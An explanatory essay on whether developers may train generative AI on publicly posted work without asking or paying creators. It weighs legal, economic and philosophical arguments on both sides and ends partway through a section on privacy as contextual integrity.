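# The collective-benefit argument for training AI on publicly posted work, and its critics

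## What developers collect, and the argument from benefit to everyone

Generative AI models, the systems behind image generators, code generators and chatbots such as ChatGPT, get their abilities from enormous collections of human work. Much of that work comes from the public web, including news articles, blog posts, forum answers, photographs and software. The companies and research groups that train the models (developers) mostly neither asked nor paid the people who made it (creators). One defence of this practice, the collective-benefit argument, is that developers don't need to ask or pay creators because AI trained on public work benefits everyone. Critics object on several grounds, which are easy to confuse.

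Publicly posted work is anything a person can reach online without paying or logging in, whether or not it is under copyright.

### From a post to a product

Suppose a baker publishes a bread recipe, with advice and photographs, on a personal blog. Sooner or later a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds, will copy the post. This automatic copying of pages in bulk, called scraping, is older than generative AI. Tori Noble pointed out on Techdirt in June 2026 that journalists use it to investigate discrimination and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old websites.

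Developers set some limits on their crawlers. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says the company's crawler stays out of password-protected pages and respects robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. The file cannot block a crawler by itself. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026), a paper from the US technology think tank ITIF, says compliance is voluntary in the United States and mandatory in the European Union.

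A developer can get the blog's text without crawling it, because Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has been saving copies of the web for years and lets anyone download them. In a court filing answering a lawsuit by novelists and other authors, OpenAI (2026) lists Common Crawl's index of billions of web pages among its sources. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a more detailed public account of a language model whose makers started from 104 Common Crawl releases holding 252.6 billion documents. This material supplied most of the text for the main stage of training.

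Developers then filter what they have collected. The dataset described in *CuraWeb* (2026) starts from twelve years of Common Crawl, with page headers and advertisements stripped out and only English text kept. Removing exact duplicates cut it from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blacklist of spam and adult sites cut it to 39.1 billion. Nearly all the documents removed at this stage were repeats, so an ordinary recipe in English would probably remain until the later rounds of selection for quality. Code goes through a similar process. The pipeline in *Seed-Coder* (2025) starts with code from the hosting site GitHub and from web archives, and removes duplicates first.

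The *Olmo 3* team kept only the most recently crawled copy from each cluster of matching documents. If another site reposted the baker's recipe, the dataset may contain the repost instead of the original, which could make it harder to trace or pay the baker.

Software next converts the surviving text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words, and cuts it into excerpts. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start as random values. In OpenAI's example, the model receives the excerpt "drink red wine with" and produces a list of possible next words with a probability for each, such as 35% for "chicken" and 20% for "beef". The training program compares the list with the word that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. It repeats this millions of times, over hundreds of billions to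 tens of trillions of words. Image models work on a related principle, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes them as learning how pixels relate to one another and to the captions beside them.

OpenAI's claim that a model keeps no copies of what it processes, only adjusted parameters, is too strong as a general rule. OpenAI explains in its own court filing that a model can memorise and reproduce a passage that recurs many times in the data. An expert for the authors suing OpenAI ran more than 5.3 million prompts, most of which fed the models passages from the books and told them to continue, and obtained one unbroken stretch of 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*. In ordinary use such reproduction is very rare. OpenAI's expert searched 95 million ChatGPT outputs for text from the 212 books in the suit and found 14 passages. The risk of word-for-word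 reproduction is therefore small for a much-quoted bestseller and almost zero for a recipe that appeared once on a blog.

After this stage, developers train the model further to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests, test it, and put it on the market. OpenAI offers ChatGPT free and also sells other companies access to its models so they can build products on them. Some developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. By then, the baker's page has been copied in full several times, onto the crawler's servers and into successive versions of the dataset, and has very slightly changed a model that someone else owns.

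### Public is not the same as free to use

Three terms for online work are easy to confuse. *Publicly accessible* work is work that anyone can reach, whatever its copyright status. A newspaper story that is free to read, for instance, is normally under full copyright. *Openly licensed* work is also under copyright, but its owner has given everyone permission in advance to use it, usually with conditions. Anyone who republishes a Wikipedia article, for example, must credit the source and share any changes on the same terms. Work in the *public domain*, such as the text of the Gettysburg Address, has no copyright, either because it expired or because it never existed, and anyone may use it in any way.

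Developers collect all three together. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a disclosure that state law requires, lists both data that copyright may protect and data in the public domain. The two are hard to tell apart. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Joe Mullin opposed a California bill that would make developers list the copyrighted works they use. He noted that one online image may have a registered copyright and the next may have a free licence, and that the information needed to distinguish them is often missing.

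Work can also be publicly accessible without its creator having posted it. OpenAI trained two early models on books from Library Genesis, a site that distributes pirated copies. It stopped using that site for later models, but acknowledges that some, if not all, of the authors' books exist in whole or part on other public websites from which it collected text. The authors did not post those novels themselves, so an argument based on the creator's choice to post in public cannot cover such cases.

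### Four ideas behind the dispute

From the moment a work exists in fixed form, copyright gives its maker control over who may copy it. Copyright protects expression (the baker's sentences and photographs) but not facts or methods, so anyone may bake the bread or explain the technique in new words. The owner, or rightsholder, is often a publisher or record label that the creator signed the copyright over to, so a payment to rightsholders may never reach the creator.

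Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission. According to Ohio State University Libraries, a court considers the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for it. No single factor decides the matter, and judges have begun to apply the test to AI training. The Supreme Court has also said that courts should consider the public benefits the copying is likely to produce, so developers can use the collective-benefit argument in litigation as well as in public relations. The EU permits automated analysis of accessible text unless the rightsholder has reserved the right in machine-readable form.

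Economists call a good non-rival when one person can use it without leaving less for others. A recipe is non-rival, unlike a loaf of bread. Training a model on a blog post also leaves the post unchanged, which is a large part of the appeal for defenders of free training. But non-rival use can still cause harm. If readers start getting their recipes from a chatbot, a baker who posts recipes online loses those visitors.

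A commons is a resource that a community shares, together with the rules for maintaining it. Both sides use the word about the web, but they emphasise different parts of the definition. ITIF, which wants training on public data to stay lawful, describes websites and collaborative projects such as Wikipedia as "a shared pool of knowledge" that developers should remain free to use. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) emphasise maintenance in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, written for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, and Creative Commons, the organisation behind the most common open licences. They say the open web rested on a bargain in which creators and publishers supplied content and platforms sent back acknowledgement and traffic, and that AI has broken it. They see reciprocity, the principle that those who gain from others' contributions owe them something in return,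 as one of the things that sustain the commons.

### How developers connect their mission to their data

"Benefit to all of mankind" is shorthand for related claims that developers word differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) said, "Our mission is to benefit all of humanity," and counted creators and publishers among the beneficiaries. It gave this mission as a reason for collecting widely, arguing that models can serve more people when their data covers more languages, cultures and subjects. OpenAI described its main source as publicly available information. It said it excluded sites that had opted out or that it knew had paywalls, and that it paid for access to material outside the public web, such as private archives. It did not pursue paid partnerships for "purely publicly available information."

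OpenAI also made concessions in the post. It believed that training was already legal as fair use, but felt that it should help build a "broadly beneficial social contract for content". It admitted that robots.txt was an incomplete remedy, because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears, and it promised a tool called Media Manager, due by 2025, that would let creators identify their works and exclude them.

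OpenAI's *Data Partnerships*, an invitation to organisations to contribute material, gives almost the same reason: AI that is safe and beneficial to all of humanity "requires as broad a training dataset as possible." Here the reason supports a request for data, so the need for breadth does not by itself show that developers may use material without asking. That conclusion also requires the claim that asking would leave them with too little data.

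Google takes a similar position in milder language. Its *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* says that AI "has the potential to benefit everyone", calls training on the open web fair use, and recommends that developers let websites opt out. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) compares such training to an art student finding inspiration while walking through a gallery. Google, too, reports paying for specialised material that is not public. OpenAI has meanwhile grown blunter. Its web page *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* declares that "fair use benefits everyone" and accuses the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday". Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), a critical article on a copyright blog, observes that leading developers consistently use the language of public benefit when they ask for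 a broad reading of fair use.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Models trained on publicly posted work bring large benefits.
2. The benefits reach everyone.
3. Training takes nothing from creators.
4. Asking creators, or paying them, would prevent the benefits.
5. So developers owe creators neither a request nor a payment.

Few people state all five steps, but OpenAI's filing in the authors' case contains a legal version of each. OpenAI cites "innumerable public benefits" and more than a billion users, and denies that the authors were meaningfully harmed. It argues that each work is a tiny part of the whole and that negotiating a licence would cost far more than the work adds. It also quotes the Supreme Court's statement that a fair use needs no permission. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the parallel filing against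 the news publishers, adds that copyright exists chiefly to promote progress and only secondarily to reward authors. These are legal arguments, but step 5 is usually a moral claim as well, and a developer who won every case could still owe creators something.

Several steps in the argument are less precise than they seem. "Everyone" in premise 2 might mean that anyone with an internet connection can use a free chatbot, or that everyone ends up better off, including creators. Only the second claim would be a reply to an illustrator who has gained a chatbot but lost half her commissions. A billion users, about one person in eight, is good evidence that chatbots reach many people, but fairly weak evidence that everyone is better off. People who never use a chatbot could still benefit, though, if AI speeds up medical research.

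Premise 4 joins two claims, and one could be true without the other. OpenAI's point about negotiating costs applies to separate deals with millions of owners. It has much less force against a levy, a charge set by law on developers that goes into a fund for creators or institutions, because nobody would have to negotiate over individual works. The opt-outs are also a problem for the premise. OpenAI and Google both say they let websites refuse, and both continue to build leading models. Honouring the refusals received so far has evidently not prevented the benefits, though asking everyone in advance might have a different effect.

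The argument therefore has a strong and a weak version. Developers need no permission under either. They owe no payment under the strong version, but under the weak one they owe something in return, which could be money, credit, free access to the models or support for the sites they draw on. OpenAI's stated practice on purely public information is the strong version with an opt-out, though its talk of a social contract leans towards the weak one. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who want to preserve fair use and restore reciprocity, are also closer to the weak version.

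Defenders of open training put most of their effort into premises 1, 3 and 4. Critics who want developers to ask first can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. The step to 5 relies on an unstated principle that a creator has no claim against a use that helps everyone, leaves the creator no worse off and could not happen otherwise. These critics hold that the choice belongs to the creator even then. Creators who complain that they get nothing back dispute premise 2, and those who have lost income also dispute premise 3. Supporters of compulsory payment agree that asking is impractical but hold that paying is practical, which leaves the weak version intact. The other half of premise 4 depends on a factual question, whether developers could build good models from work they have permission to use.

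The evidence on jobs, sales and web traffic bears on the first three premises. So does market dilution, in which a flood of AI-made work lowers demand for human work. Dilution can harm creators even if no model ever reproduces anything they made. The worry about the commons concerns premise 3 over a longer period. Training one model removes nothing from the web, but if creators respond by posting less or moving their work behind logins, later readers will lose access to it and later developers will have less to train on. In US courts, the dispute is mostly over premises 1 and 3, because fair use requires judges to compare the public's gain with the harm to the market for the original.

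## The case for letting anyone train on public work

Supporters of the view that anyone may train on public work without asking or paying include investors in AI start-ups, the Trump administration, a number of copyright scholars and a digital-rights group that distrusts large technology companies. Together, their six main arguments make a good case against requiring a separate licence for every work, and a weaker case that developers owe creators nothing.

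### What copyright leaves free

OpenAI's view that copyright exists chiefly to promote progress has a basis in the US Constitution, which lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in the New York court hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI, relies on the same clause. It argues that training respects the line between expression and ideas because it uses the author's words only to find patterns of vocabulary, syntax and knowledge, without showing anyone the copies.

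The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026), in *Arguments in Favor of AI Fair Use*, applies the same idea to the finished model. He writes that training turns sentences and pictures into a "latent space", a kind of mathematical map that places every subject relative to every other. He says the map contains no one's expression and that nobody can run the process backwards to recover the originals. The blogger giovanh argues instead from the structure of copyright law, which reserves a short list of acts to the author, above all copying, and leaves people free to do anything else. Learning is not on the list so, on this argument, a creator can decide who sees a work but cannot forbid those people to learn from it.

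People have also predicted the ruin of the arts before. *Don't Rewrite Copyright Over AI Hype* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, recalls that the composer John Philip Sousa expected the player piano and the gramophone to destroy composition. Film studios said much the same about the video recorder in the 1980s, and the Supreme Court declined to expand copyright to stop it. The player piano is a poor example for EFF, though, because composers were paid as the machines spread. In 1909, Congress let makers of piano rolls and records use a song without asking once its owner had allowed one such recording, but required them to pay two cents a copy.

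Kelly's picture of the model is too simple, because models sometimes memorise passages, as the 1,899 consecutive words from *A Game of Thrones* showed. He also likens training copies to the temporary copy a phone makes when it loads a web page, but developers store their datasets, filter them repeatedly and reuse them. The argument from the list of reserved acts also has a gap, because although nobody needs permission to learn, a developer has to copy a work before training on it, and copying is on the list. The interviewee in Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?* doubts that most generative AI is good for society but opposes regulating it through copyright. Even so, the interviewee says everyone agrees that these copies need fair use or some other justification.

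Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar who agrees with most of the Justice Department's submission, thinks it separates training from output too sharply. He imagines a developer who trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels, and the model reliably produces stories that closely reproduce J.K. Rowling's characters, plots and prose. He says it would be very artificial to claim that this output reveals nothing about the copying behind it. General-purpose models are very different from the one in his example, so Sag's correction does little to weaken OpenAI's position.

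Copyright's public purpose also supports creators more than the department suggests. In an opinion the department quotes, the Supreme Court said the immediate effect of copyright law is "a fair return for an author's creative labor." Writers produce new books partly because they expect to earn money from them, so a rule that cut those earnings far enough would leave the public with fewer books. A judge who accepts that copyright exists for the public must still determine whether free training benefits the public.

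A win in court would not settle the moral question either. The *Amicus Brief of IP Law Professors* (2025), filed in a case authors brought against Meta, argues that fair use concerns the production of knowledge, not "fairness" in general.

### A use that leaves the original unchanged

Training is non-rival even at the scale of the whole internet. The novelist Robin Sloan (2025), in *Is it okay?*, an essay that finds good points on both sides, observes that training a language model on all of it leaves it unchanged. Economists consider it inefficient to charge for a non-rival good, because any price above zero turns away some people whose use would have taken nothing from anyone. If a graduate student gives up a project because she cannot afford a licence, the people who posted the work gain nothing.

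The argument for free use works best for work that already exists. Once a recipe is online, the ideal price for one more use is zero, but bakers who know the price will always be zero have less reason to write another. Copyright is a compromise between allowing free use and rewarding new work. Many people who post online never expected money, and their incentive is more likely to be readers, credit or conversation.

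Collecting the work also imposes costs on the websites that host it. Matt Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, acknowledges that some websites restrict crawlers because they bring expensive traffic. This admission carries some weight because Andreessen Horowitz, which published the essay, is a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI companies and has money at stake in keeping their training data free. The cost of one visit is small, but it is considerable for a volunteer-run archive that dozens of crawlers visit every day.

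Models are also non-rival, which is a harder problem for commercial developers. A competitor could copy a model's parameters without leaving the developer with any less, yet OpenAI keeps the parameters of its leading models to itself and sells access. If non-rival things should be free, the model should be free as well as the recipe. A developer could reply that training is expensive and nobody would pay for it without a chance of earning the money back, which is the baker's answer on a larger scale. Kelly is more consistent. He hopes for publicly funded models, trained on all texts in all languages, that anyone could use at cost, and he wants fair use to cover training so that such models can exist. His argument supports public models much better than it supports a company that takes in public work and sells the result.

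### Everyone learns from earlier work

Creators have always drawn on the work of others, mostly without paying for it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compares this to AI training in *Training Generative AI*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. He had seen aspiring artists sitting on the floor of the Getty Museum in Los Angeles, copying masterpieces. Programming teachers tell students to read open-source code, which anyone may study and reuse. Most people consider both practices fair, and Ng asks whether it is fair for a computer to do the same.

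The U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. Didion went on to publish books that competed with Hemingway's, and nobody thinks she owed him a fee for each one. In giovanh's view, a duty to pay for influence would also be a disaster for artists, because they would have to document the source of every idea and technique, and only large corporations could manage the paperwork.

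The comparison rests on a broader argument that if every work is partly borrowed, its maker can hardly claim all the value that others find in it. In *The Ecstasy of Deep Influence*, Rao applies to language models a 2007 essay by the novelist Jonathan Lethem that attacked narrow views of originality and authors' rights. Kelly points out that there are more hours of *Star Wars* reviews than of *Star Wars* films, so a model may owe most of its knowledge of the films to people who wrote about them and were themselves borrowing.

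The usual objection to the learning analogy concerns scale and speed. Sloan rejects the analogy entirely because no human, however well read, could answer a million people at once, forever. Ng concedes much of this, writing that a model can study far more images and code than any person and can produce far more of them, faster and more cheaply, which may devalue human work. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 86,000 years to read that much.

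Scale matters because the custom of learning freely from others' work developed among people, who can learn and produce only so much. An art student spends years studying a few hundred painters and then becomes one more painter. People accepted this without having to decide whether they would also accept a machine that learns from every painter and supplies every customer. Similar changes of scale have required new rules elsewhere. Few people mind a neighbour who notices who comes and goes on the street, but most would want some say over a camera network that logged every visitor to every house in the city, even if each camera saw only what a neighbour sees.

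Another difference is that a company can own a model, copy it and rent it out, whereas what Didion learned from Hemingway stayed with her. People's freedom to learn rests on their freedom to think, and software has no such freedom. Perault avoids this difficulty by assigning the "freedom to learn" to the people who use AI. That is convincing for someone who asks a chatbot to summarise an article they could have read anyway, but less convincing for the company that trained the chatbot, because the company is building a product.

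A further objection, from Cybernetic Forests' *The Guild of St. Luke*, is that artists learn by making things with their hands and not just by looking. That is a fair point about the word "learning", but it matters little here because a machine that learned exactly as people do would raise the same problem of scale.

Scale alone cannot show that training is wrong, because it multiplies the benefits as well as the harms. Search engines also copy the web in bulk without asking each site. But given the difference in scale, permission for people to learn freely does not automatically extend to machines, so defenders need some other reason. The debt that all creators owe to earlier culture is a poor one. Creators more or less repay it by adding works that others can learn from, and developers who train on nearly everything owe the most. Sloan thinks that if their models mainly crowd out human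 writing, developers will have denied others the opportunity they benefited from themselves.

Ng hopes that AI can keep developing quickly "for the benefit of all", but he also suggests several ways to treat creators fairly, including a consistent opt-out, compulsory compensation, public funding for artists, and a waiting period before works become available for training.

### People who are not in court

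Most people who gain from AI training take no part in the lawsuits over it. McSherry and Noble (2026), in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, give this as EFF's reason for submitting its own brief in the OpenAI litigation. The result, they write, will affect billions of people whom neither the authors nor the big technology companies represent, including researchers, journalists, activists and people with disabilities. A blind person, for example, may rely on a model to describe photographs without knowing that a court is deciding how developers may train it.

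In *Zombie Copyright*, Lawrence Lessig (2026) recalls that when Congress and the courts worked out how copyright should apply to the internet, about thirty years ago, record labels and film studios had effective lobbyists and the public had very few. Lessig thinks this imbalance helped extend a law that had mainly concerned commercial publishers to practically everyone, including someone who emails a photograph to a friend. Mike Masnick (2026), in *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, fears a similar spread today. Masnick distrusts both OpenAI and the Justice Department, but thinks a ruling against training would also endanger search engines, book scanning, reverse engineering and research that analyses large bodies of text.

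EFF has some evidence for the worry about research. Studies have found that this kind of text analysis is more common in countries whose law protects it from copyright claims. EFF also cites AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes and that scientists use to develop drugs. AlphaFold is a weak example because it learned from protein structures and sequences in public scientific databases, so a rule about novels or news photographs would hardly have affected it.

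Lawmakers could also protect researchers directly. The EU has a separate copyright exception for research organisations and holds commercial developers to a different rule. But the boundary between the two groups is blurry. University researchers pioneered training on very large collections of copyrighted material, and companies took the method over once it worked. Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, is a commercial laboratory.

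Most creators are also unrepresented in court. A newspaper can sue OpenAI, but nobody speaks for the baker, the volunteer who answers questions on a forum or the amateur photographer. Many of them also use chatbots, and their interests as users may or may not outweigh their interests as creators. EFF cannot settle that by counting them all on the side of the public.

Sloan judges each application separately. Image generators are probably not acceptable, in Sloan's view, because they use the world's pictures only to make more pictures. General language models probably are, since people use them for translation, programming and much else that does not compete with the writing they were trained on. Sloan thinks a model that helped cure several diseases would justify the training even if it wrecked the existing arts. In early 2025, Sloan put the chance of major scientific advances at between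 10% and 50% and expected to know more within a few years. The evidence has since moved in the defenders' favour. By September 2026, the Justice Department could point to an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

### Who could afford to ask

EFF argues that requiring developers to license the work they train on would leave the field to companies that already own large collections or can afford to buy access to them. The owner of a collection can also refuse to license it. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, one of the two companies that dominate legal research. Westlaw refused to license them and sued, and the lawsuit drove Ross out of business. Westlaw is a subscription service, so the dispute did not concern publicly posted work, but the owner of a public website could refuse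 a competitor in the same way.

The U.S. Department of Justice makes a similar but hedged prediction that only the largest companies "might" have the capital to pay licence fees. It adds that the fees would go disproportionately to old media companies, because they own the biggest archives. The department takes no position on whether general licensing would be feasible. Perault argues on behalf of what he calls "Little Tech", meaning the start-ups and entrepreneurs that a firm like Andreessen Horowitz backs. The firm's interest explains the emphasis on start-ups over, say, public libraries, but it does not make the argument wrong.

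Large developers might welcome a duty to pay for training material. Lemley and Noti-Victor, two law professors, ask why companies such as OpenAI and Amazon buy licences for material that fair use may let them use for free. One possibility, which they call anticompetitive acquiescence, is that each deal helps to establish payment as the legal norm, which would protect rich companies from new rivals that can't afford to pay.

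Shishene Jing (2026), in *Fears of “Anticompetitive Acquiescence” in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that rightsholders have little to gain from suing a small company with no cash, so the norm would not bind start-ups in practice. This is only partly reassuring, because such a start-up would still be breaking the law and relying on having too little money to be worth suing. It would become a target as soon as it succeeded, and its investors would presumably take that risk into account.

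Other critics deny that licence fees are special. Copyhype observes that they are one business cost among many, and blames developers for the lack of a functioning market, since no seller can set a price while buyers treat everything as free. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, thinks developers could manage deals with professional publishers, whose main US trade association has only about 110 members. Stratton used to be a lawyer for that association, so this side also has a financial interest to allow for. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for competition authorities to intervene in generative AI at this stage, but a considerable basis for enforcing copyright more strongly so that high-quality creative work continues to be financed.

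Developers have mostly paid nothing for public text so far, yet a handful of very large companies lead the industry, largely because chips and data centres are expensive. Licence fees would add to that barrier, by an amount that depends on how they are set. A flat price for each work would hit start-ups hardest, while a payment in proportion to revenue, which some levies would require, would cost a company with no sales almost nothing. The argument that payment would favour large firms is therefore strong against compulsory individual licensing but fairly weak against payment in general.

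EFF also doubts that new rights would help working artists, and past licensing deals support that doubt. Google reportedly paid one music label more than $400 million in an earlier round of deals, and the big labels together received 18% of Spotify, but labels often failed to share such payments with musicians. EFF borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's comparison that giving artists more copyright is like giving a bullied child more lunch money. It would prefer stronger competition law and better protection for workers. Those measures might well do more for artists, but a developer who supports them only as an alternative to paying artists has not yet given them anything.

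### What one essay is worth

No single work makes much difference to a large model. Kelly estimates that 99% of almost every source is redundant, because other sources contain the same information. He gives no evidence for the figure, and developers remove many of the duplicates before training, but the general point is sound. If one average essay were left out, nobody could detect the change in the model's answers. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), Matthew Sag puts the marginal contribution of any one book or post at "approximately zero".

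A rough calculation gives a sense of the amounts. Take an essay of 2,700 tokens, which is about 2,000 words, and a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's. Then

share of the corpus = 2,700 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 = 1.8 in 10 billion.

If the developer earns $10 billion in a year, the essay's share of that revenue is

$10,000,000,000 × 1.8 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = $1.80.

Even $1.80 is generous, because it assumes that all the revenue goes to the writers and none to chips, electricity or staff. Sloan believes the data supplies close to 90% of a model's value but would accept 50%, which would reduce the essay's share to between $0.90 and $1.62. Sag calculates that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write 15 trillion tokens. At the same rate, a year of the newspaper would be worth roughly $32,000.

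Developers have agreed to pay publishers and platforms hundreds of millions of dollars in total, which suggests that they do not value all tokens equally. Sag says much of that money pays for other things, including access to paywalled articles, more reliable delivery than scraping, and the right to show summaries of current news. Even if an essay were worth a hundred times the average, its author would be owed only $180 a year. These figures support OpenAI's point about the cost of negotiating with individual authors.

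This argument applies equally to every essay in the corpus, which could hold about 5.6 billion pieces of that length. If each contributed nothing, the whole corpus would contribute nothing, which is plainly false. The mistake is to measure each work by what would happen if it alone were missing. Suppose two blogs explain the same bread technique and a model needs only one of them to learn it. Removing either blog alone changes nothing, so each has a marginal value of zero, but removing both loses the technique. Economists have a standard method for this, the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of joining. It would credit each blog with half the value of the technique, and the credits always add up to the total.

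The philosopher Derek Parfit made the moral version of the point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a large number of wounded men lying thirsty in a desert, and an equal number of helpers who each have a pint of water. The helpers can pour their pints into a cart that will take the water to the men, who will share it equally. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop, too little for him to notice. Parfit argued that a helper would still be wrong to keep a pint on those grounds, because together the pints relieve terrible thirst. He concluded that people should ask what their act does as one of a set of acts, as well as what it does alone.

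Each essay in a model's training data is like a pint of water in Parfit's example. A developer cannot dismiss the contributions one at a time and then keep the value of all of them. But Parfit was writing about what people ought to do, not what contributors can claim afterwards, so his case does not prove that each writer should get $1.80. In the same chapter, he also warned against dividing a joint achievement into equal shares and treating each share as one person's effect, since this can lead a rescuer to join a mission that already has enough people. His argument does support a debt to contributors as a group, which a developer could conceivably repay without sending anyone money. Free access to a good chatbot is worth more than $1.80 a year to almost anyone who uses it, though it may not make up for lost commissions.

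Because each contribution is small, honouring one creator's refusal also costs the developer little. If an essay brings in at most $1.80, leaving it out costs the developer at most $1.80, and the public would not notice its absence. A defender can answer that millions of creators might refuse at once and that the combined loss would be serious. That may be true, but a defender who counts the works together when creators refuse cannot then count them one by one when creators ask for something in return.

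## The case for asking first

In October 2024, more than 10,000 writers, musicians, actors and other creators signed a one-sentence Statement on AI Training. The composer Ed Newton-Rex organised it after leaving Stability AI because the company treated training on copyrighted work as fair use. The signatories called the unlicensed use of creative works for training "a major, unjust threat" to the livelihoods of the people who made them, and said it "must not be permitted".

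That sentence combines a complaint about income with a complaint about permission. The complaint about income would no longer apply if incomes held up, but a creator can object to unlicensed use without losing any money. People who want developers to ask first rely mainly on the complaint about permission. They can accept that one essay is worth at most $1.80 to a developer and that AI benefits everyone, and still hold that the decision belonged to the creator. They then have to explain where the creator's authority comes from, and the main philosophical theories support it only in part.

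### Rights as limits on good ends

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that good results cannot justify violating a person's rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he began by noting that people often make a sacrifice for the sake of a larger benefit to themselves. He argued that this does not justify a society in imposing sacrifices on some members for the larger benefit of the rest, because a society consists of separate people and the ones who benefit are not the ones who make the sacrifice. He concluded that rights are "side constraints", or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. On this view, nobody may kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from murdering three.

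If an illustrator has a right of this kind over her drawings, it makes no difference how many people benefit from training on them. A developer would have to show that she never had the right or that she gave it up.

Nozick did allow exceptions. He left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". That exception might cover a model needed to stop a pandemic, but not one that drafts emails. He also argued, in a chapter on risk, that people may sometimes cross another person's boundary without consent if they fully compensate that person. Lawyers call this protection by a liability rule, as opposed to a property rule, which lets the owner refuse. A liability rule would let developers train first and pay afterwards, which is not what supporters of asking first want. Nozick was uneasy about such a system, conceding in the same chapter that it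 "embodies the use of persons as means". When he later discussed property, he returned to the owner's right to refuse.

The bigger gap is that Nozick's argument does not show which rights people have. Almost everyone agrees that people have a right not to be killed, but it is much less obvious that a baker has a right to stop a computer from calculating how often "flour" follows "bread" in her recipe. Showing that she has this right requires a theory of what she owns.

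### What creators own

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intellectual Property* distinguishes utilitarian, Lockean and personality-based moral justifications for intellectual property. The utilitarian justification, the usual one for copyright, is that rewarding authors gives the public more books. It rests only on public benefit, so it cannot support a right that holds regardless of that benefit.

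John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people own themselves and therefore own their labour. Someone who gathers acorns in a wood mixes that labour with something unowned and so comes to own the acorns, at least where "enough, and as good" is left for others. This condition is easier to meet for recipes than for acorns, since a baker who writes a bread recipe leaves everyone else free to do the same.

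It is harder to say how much her labour entitles her to. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. One essay in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is much like the juice. In *Justifying Intellectual Property*, the philosopher Edwin Hettinger found the arguments from labour and from desert inadequate. He thought the strongest case for intellectual property was that it encourages the creation and spread of new work, but added that this case depends on unresolved factual questions.

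Developers also can't easily use Locke's theory to claim a model outright while denying creators any share in it. They put a great deal of labour into their models, but on material that other people had already worked on. In Locke's terms, they collected acorns that someone else had gathered.

Under the personality theory, a work such as a poem belongs to its maker because it expresses who she is. In *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property*, Hughes (1988) traces this theory to the German philosopher G.W.F. Hegel, who thought that people become fully themselves by giving their will a form in the outside world. The same idea underlies moral rights in European law, which let authors insist on being named and object to distortions of their work. In France, authors keep these rights even after selling the copyright.

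Hughes thinks the theory fits the arts best, and notes that poetry seems to express more personality than the design of a microchip. The theory would therefore give a strong claim to an illustrator whose name people type into image generators to get pictures in her style, but very little claim to someone who once explained on a forum how to restart a printer.

Hegel's remarks on copying apply to the AI dispute. He thought that an artist who copied a painting by hand produced something of his own, because the copy depended on his skill. But a machine could reproduce a book without any talent, so he believed a writer who sold one copy kept the right to make more. Hegel also said that the purpose of such a work is for other people to understand it and make it part of their own thinking. His theory therefore supports an objection to the mechanical copying that comes before training, but gives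 authors no general power over what others learn from them. Model training falls between copying and learning, because it is mechanical but also resembles learning.

### Information shared for one purpose

Some objections to scraping have nothing to do with ownership. Copyright doesn't protect facts such as a person's address or medical condition, yet most people would object to finding them in a training dataset. The information scientist Helen Nissenbaum explained why in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), arguing that information should move only in ways that suit the setting it came from.

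Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each movement of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. If any of these changes, the movement may break the norms of the original setting. She uses this to challenge the defence that "public is public". Court records, for example, were open to anyone long before the internet, but people had to visit a courthouse to read them. Putting them online changed who was likely to receive them and on what terms.

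A jobseeker's résumé shows how this applies to training. The jobseeker is both the sender and the subject, employers are the recipients, and the unspoken terms are that they will use the résumé to consider her for a job. When a developer scrapes it, the recipient and the terms change, even though the résumé is the same.

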